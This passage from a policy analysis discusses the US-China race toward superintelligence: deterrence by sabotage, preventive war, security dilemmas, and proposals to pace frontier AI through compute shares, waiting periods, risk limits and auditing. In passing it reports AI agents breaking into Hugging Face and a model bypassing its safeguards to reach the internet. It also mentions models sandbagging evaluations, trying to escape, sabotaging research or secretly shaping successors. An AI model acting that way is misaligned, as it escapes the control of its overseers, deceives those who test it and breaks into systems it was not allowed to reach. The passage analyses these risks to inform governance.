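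Even a credible threat might not deter the leader. In an earlier critique, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that a country loses much the same thing by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope to succeed. The argument is weaker for missile strikes, which would also destroy the chips that serve ordinary customers. But a cyberattack, the most likely kind of sabotage, is also the least frightening because it might only spoil a training run.

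Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't stop a determined government. The government would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would also have better evidence of its intentions.

### How likely is an attack?

In his later review for IAPS, Oscar Delaney gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying the three gives MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working roughly as its proponents expect.

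The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That needn't mean nuclear war, since Delaney counts cyberattacks and cable cutting as attacks, as well as missile strikes. It is still a high risk for a system meant to provide stability. The estimates are one analyst's judgment, and the last two depend on each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

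*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a preventive war is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leader might therefore be the attacker. Before AGI exists, a government would have to start a war based on a forecast. A country that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have better weapons, and neither side could trust the other's promises. Bertrand Russell used similar logic when he suggested threatening the Soviet Union while only the United States had atomic weapons.

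RAND's work links the odds of an attack to what leaders believe about AGI. The newsletter Import AI concludes from this that telling governments how powerful AI could become might make them more careful with it, but might also make them more willing to attack a country that was about to build it.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues against racing from the same assumptions used to justify it. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand the stakes and mainly want to survive. If both are true, China has as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to start one.

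Under these assumptions, they see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but that contradicts the assumption that governments understand the stakes. The United States might keep the project secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or China might think it could win, but only if the race were close enough for the United States to lose.

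The race is fairly close in late 2026, so the lack of attacks so far is weak evidence that a larger lead would be safe. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the policies Anthropic wants in order to lengthen the American lead could also remove one of China's main reasons for patience.

They expect that China might try a limited attack, using hackers, conventional weapons or possibly small nuclear weapons. It would be gambling that the United States also wanted to avoid an all-out nuclear war. It would only need to destroy enough data centres to remove the American lead.

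The winner-take-all belief also implies a greater danger of losing control of the AI, because it depends on a very fast takeoff, which leaves the least time for safety checks. An AI that could defeat a rival superpower's armed forces could presumably also defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that even a controlled superintelligence could destroy American democracy by giving a few people enormous power.

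A supporter of racing can accept all this and still argue that stopping while China carried on would be worse. Katzke and Futerman answer that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each country would stop if it were confident the other would too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds this true only in some circumstances. In its model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If two countries are nearly level and neither fears a catastrophe enough, racing is the only stable outcome. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing to overtake it. Katzke and Futerman's answer therefore depends on governments fearing a loss of control much more than they appear to now.

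### The security dilemma

Rendall and colleagues name three risks for a country that races to superintelligence: a rival could win, the race could start a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI. They use the security dilemma to explain how war might start. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states respond by protecting themselves, and all of them can end up in more danger.

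If the United States built an AI to find and repair weaknesses in its military networks, the same AI could find weaknesses in China's, and China would have no reliable way to tell which use the Americans intended. China might then build a similar AI to protect itself, which would worry the Americans. Rendall and colleagues, like Ó hÉigeartaigh, warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

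AI makes this dilemma worse because it is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that they were stronger, so both might enter a war expecting to win. One of them might not know that hackers had disabled part of its defences. Faster, more automated weapons would also leave less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker state might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions.

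Critics such as Fearon think nuclear weapons, including those on submarines, would survive even an attack planned by superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a disarming strike could make a government quick to launch in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified.

A crisis over Taiwan could combine these dangers. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so China could hurt American AI by cutting off that supply, without attacking the United States directly. IAPS notes that attacks on American data centres would also seem less extraordinary if fighting had already broken out.

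Rendall and colleagues are nevertheless cautious about predicting a preventive war. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and governments would find an obvious intelligence explosion harder to dismiss. A similar dilemma could arise between people and an AI. If people feared that the AI was about to gain power over them, and it expected them to switch it off, each would have a reason to act first.

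Mazarr thinks these accounts exaggerate how suddenly power would shift. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others, so no country would get a single moment to impose its will. He also sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders currently expect such a moment. His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines promises not to attack each other's AI with better intelligence gathering, continued investment, and data centres that are dispersed, hidden and well defended. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours making the AI industry more resilient rather than trying to win the race or restrict it.

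Mazarr admits that promises alone wouldn't be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He also wants to protect AI projects so that nobody is tempted to attack them, and these defences could help even if nobody believed the promises. But MAIM requires nearly the opposite, since Hendrycks and Khoja want the projects to remain vulnerable so that nobody can safely try to dominate.

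If progress is gradual, Mazarr's approach seems better, because a follower has less to fear from a project it can't destroy. If takeoff is fast, the same defences could lead the follower to strike before they are ready. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic makes gradual progress a less safe assumption, though it doesn't show that takeoff will be fast.

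## Can the competitors slow down together?

In 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported slower AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training new models. But no agreement yet limits how fast any company or country may develop AI. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September promised to have their safety controls audited, which does not require them to slow down.

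### What the companies have promised

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability advances, without necessarily stopping. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. More than 1,300 people had signed by August 4, when Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office announced his support in *STATEMENT* (2026).

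The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They didn't yet ask any company to slow down, and signing committed nobody to doing so. Zhao signed, but two weeks later the head of his company, Zuckerberg, published his essay warning against delays to American releases.

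Pachocki published an essay in September warning about scaling at maximum speed. It didn't bind OpenAI, but the company delayed training its most powerful models that month. An internal model had bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

Amodei published a three-step plan on September 12. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work. In the second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since the other two depend on rivals and governments.

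Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI, followed on September 29. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of supervision: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution"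 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated the job as done.

The companies agreed that by the end of December each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the board committees will "aim" to have met by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the accord's four layers concerns speed, so the accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

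On November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever a frontier model began training or internal use.
- The government or licensed testers could block a model's release or its training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
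- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies couldn't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

None of this binds anyone unless Congress passes it. Meanwhile, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic is free to end them. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become.

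### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work alongside a company's staff with much the same access, as supervisors do in some banks. They can examine unreleased models and how the company trains them, and report incidents that it might prefer to hide. They don't slow development by themselves, but most other rules would need someone in their position to check compliance.

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. A company that volunteers such access can withdraw it, which gives evaluators a reason to be tactful. The company may also stop them from publishing their findings, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence of faster progress. A law could protect evaluators against both kinds of pressure.

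### Rules about compute

The AI Futures Project published its proposals for pacing American companies about a week after the employees' statement. The simplest would make companies spend all their compute on serving customers, leaving none to train better models. This would in effect pause frontier development, and the group sees it as a stopgap. A company that expected the rule could generate training data in advance, and its engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

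A longer-lasting version would reserve 70 percent of each company's compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that it must publish, leaving 5 percent for capability research. The group assumes that the safety work would accidentally advance capability as much as another 5 percent would. With that total of 10 percent, Gan's equation gives a takeoff of about 28 months, compared with 18 at full speed. The extra ten months would use up most of the year that the group thinks China would need to catch up if American companies halted.

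A company could get around the customer-share rule by having a customer generate training data with its model and sell the data back. It could also train on records of what ordinary customers did. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

The obvious way to cheat on the safety share is to call ordinary research "safety". Much research improves both safety and capability, so an auditor would struggle to prove mislabelling. Having to publish the research makes this unattractive, because competitors would get the results free. But the company might then keep its best code out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with a share of only 5 percent and letting auditors approve exceptions to publication.

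Another weakness of fixed shares is that most of the extra time comes early in takeoff, when AI is less capable, rather than near the end, when the danger is greatest. The government could adjust the shares as it measured more capable models, but companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the models further on the tested skills and looking for hidden ability.

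### Making researchers use older models

Another proposal is to let companies use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public could still use the newest models. The rule would delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals. It would also slow a fast takeoff more than a slow one, because the faster models improve, the further the permitted ones would be behind the newest.

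Amodei's waiting period works the same way but is much shorter. He recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), although his own company waits only 14 days. The table below compares the rules, assuming that models' time horizons double steadily every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured, and that the newest model has a horizon of 27 hours.

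| Wait before a model may help with research | Most generations a year in which each model helps build the next | Time horizon of the model researchers may use |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 25 hours |
| 60 days | 6 | 18 hours |
| 90 days | 4 | 15 hours |
| 9 months | 1 or 2 | 5 hours |

Anthropic's 14-day wait hardly matters at today's pace. If a new generation takes three months, the wait adds about 15 percent. If automation cut development time to one month, the same wait would add almost half, so even a short wait slows development considerably once research is fast enough. The total delay would still be short. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that AI needs six more generations after recursive self-improvement takes off to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, compared with almost a year and a half for six 90-day waits.

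Auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as research. Anthropic's rule exempts safety and security work, so a company could describe a capability experiment as a safety test. A company could also keep improving an old model under its old name, unless further training restarted the clock. If exemptions made the rule too easy to evade, the AI Futures Project would prefer none.

### Limits on risk

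The group's preferred long-term rule would limit risk directly, because a company can advance slowly and still be reckless. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would set the maximum allowed. A company could move faster if it used a safer design or monitored its agents better. If its model tried to escape, the company would have to withdraw the model and fix the problem, which is more useful than training the next one more slowly.

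The suggested limit is about 1 percent a month, chosen to cut the total risk of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent. If three companies each ran a risk of 1 percent a month, the total risk would reach 40 percent in 17 months. If pacing stretched takeoff to 30 months, the total would reach 60 percent, and keeping it to about 40 percent would require a limit nearer 0.6 percent a month. Either limit is extraordinarily high. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. An AI takeover could kill everyone, yet a limit of 1 percent a month would allow almost 14,000 times as much risk per hour.

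Nobody can measure such a risk with nearly the precision of an aircraft test. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and assessors could disagree about what to count. One might say an AI has taken over when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, while another might say this happens only much later. The government could also use a vague standard to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about that, given its poor relations with the Trump administration. A rule that reserves 70 percent of compute for customers is cruder, but harder for a biased official to misuse.

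### Antitrust law and companies that stay out

Even companies that want to slow down together may not be legally allowed to agree to it. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit their output, and a promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most serious for a coordinated pause. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

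*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, describes four ways developers could pause when a model proves dangerous. Each could pause under public pressure, they could agree among themselves to pause, or they could all use one auditor and all pause if any developer's model failed its tests. In the fourth arrangement, the law would require them to test their models and pause. The second and third carry the greatest antitrust risk because they depend on an agreement between competitors. A legal requirement avoids that risk because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law.

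A law would also bind American companies that don't want to join. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it but had earlier opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown. In Gan's model, takeoff lasts only two months longer when just one of three labs holds back. A law that covered only the front-runners would leave a similar gap, since an exempt follower could use its newest model immediately while the leader waited.

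### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Each competitor also needs to know that the others are following the rules. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing can fail when a company learns of its rival's progress too late. Evaluators would therefore have to see unreleased models and report violations quickly, without revealing trade secrets. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors, because operators could erase the systems' memories after each inspection.

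The group thinks embedded auditors, whistleblower protection and heavy penalties would be enough within the United States. A large data centre is hard to hide from the people who work there, and the government can question them under threat of punishment.

Checking another country would be much harder. A government could tamper with monitoring equipment or train models in data centres it hadn't declared. The group wants governments to develop devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and ways to convert data centres so they can run models but not train them. If governments had to slow down before these tools were ready, they might need to switch off most of their AI chips to reassure one another.

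### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Washington dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "hoax", according to Parekh, and Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". A stronger argument for this view is that American companies would slow down under inspection while Chinese ones carried on, and that a lead is easier to give away than to win back. If takeoff is fast, the months given up could be the most important ones. Amodei shares part of this concern and opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

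He replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take some caution. He estimates the lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so if every American company matched Anthropic's six-week delay, the country would lose between an eighth and a quarter of it. He also wants tighter export controls, which would slow China while American companies used the time for safety work.

The AI Futures Project expects Chinese companies to have less to copy if American ones slow down, and says China might slow down too. If China were about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again. This would be fairly easy under a rule about compute shares, because companies would still have their chips and could move them back to research. But American officials would have to notice the danger in time, which could be hard if China's best models were unreleased.

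These replies work well for a delay of several weeks or a few months, but they are much weaker for an open-ended slowdown by the United States alone. Even 90-day waits could set a company back substantially, since four of them add up to a year, although the company would still make some progress with older models while it waited.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project is confident that strong pacing would be worthwhile once a company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin strong pacing now. Starting early could use up the American lead before the most dangerous stage, but a government that has never tried to pace AI might do it badly when it has to. As a compromise, the group suggests beginning with small trials, such as reserving 5 to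 20 percent of compute for published safety work.

### Do the companies mean it?

Some critics think the companies' calls for restraint are self-serving. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists accusations that the employees' statement was virtue signalling or an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Critics also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself.

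The last objection is the easiest to answer, because a company that stops alone may lose its place. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days when its chief executive recommends at least 60. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only weeks before. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, and he thinks the driver should stop.

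In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company. But he argues that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so they don't justify racing to the front to set an example.

The details of Amodei's proposal count against the charge of regulatory capture. The rules would apply to the leading companies and exempt small ones. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm it caused. A company seeking protection from regulation would normally want the federal law to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. The rules might still benefit Anthropic by slowing everyone while it was near the front, but that wouldn't make them bad for anyone else. If the critics are right about the companies'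 motives, there is even more reason to prefer an enforceable law to voluntary promises.

### When a country would choose to stop

No law can bind both the United States and China, so each would have to see a pause as in its own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May 2026, models each country's choice between racing and pausing. As before, W is the advantage of winning and C is the harm from a superintelligence that nobody controls. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent when both countries race.

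A simplified game with the same variables shows how they affect the decision. Suppose the countries are equally capable, and that whatever the winner gains, the other loses. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe falls to 10 percent if only one of them races. These are one country's expected payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −0.9W − 0.1C |
| **Race** | 0.9W − 0.1C | −0.15C |

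If the rival pauses, pausing too is better when 0.1C is more than 0.9W, or when C is more than nine times W. If the rival races, pausing is better only when C is more than 18 times W. When C is less than nine times W, both countries race even though both would be better off if both paused. Between nine and 18 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, and above 18 times, each will pause whatever the other does. The exact thresholds depend on the invented 10 percent, but whatever that figure is, a country must fear catastrophe much more to pause alone than to pause with its rival.

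Governments can therefore make a pause more attractive by reducing W as well as by taking C more seriously. A believable promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would reduce W by making losing less terrible. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins implies a very high W, and calling the warnings a hoax implies that the risk is close to zero. Racing is rational for someone with those beliefs, so Amodei and the administration disagree mostly about the size of the danger and the prize.

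The country that is behind may be the one that wants to keep racing, so China might need something in return for stopping, such as a share in the benefits or access to American chips. Offering chips would be difficult for Amodei, who wants to restrict China's supply of them while cooperating with it on safety.

### Plan A and the hotline

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an international slowdown that countries agree to before the United States has passed serious regulation of its own. All AI research becomes public, which makes violations easier to detect and gives companies less reason to race. Governments convert data centres so that they can serve customers but not train new models. The group thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with about one year for the United States acting alone.

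A long agreement would create a new danger if countries kept buying chips. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a four-year pause, a country that then broke the agreement would have 16 times as much compute as when the pause began. Under Gan's rule, its research would go four times as fast. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to stop countries from using those chips for a sudden sprint if the agreement collapsed. This destruction would resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect under MAIM, except that the countries would accept it in advance.

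The United States and China have so far begun something far more modest. During a state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can't slow either country's research or reveal how advanced it is, but it could prevent a dangerous mistake. If American AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials in Washington could warn Beijing before it mistook the intrusion for an attack.
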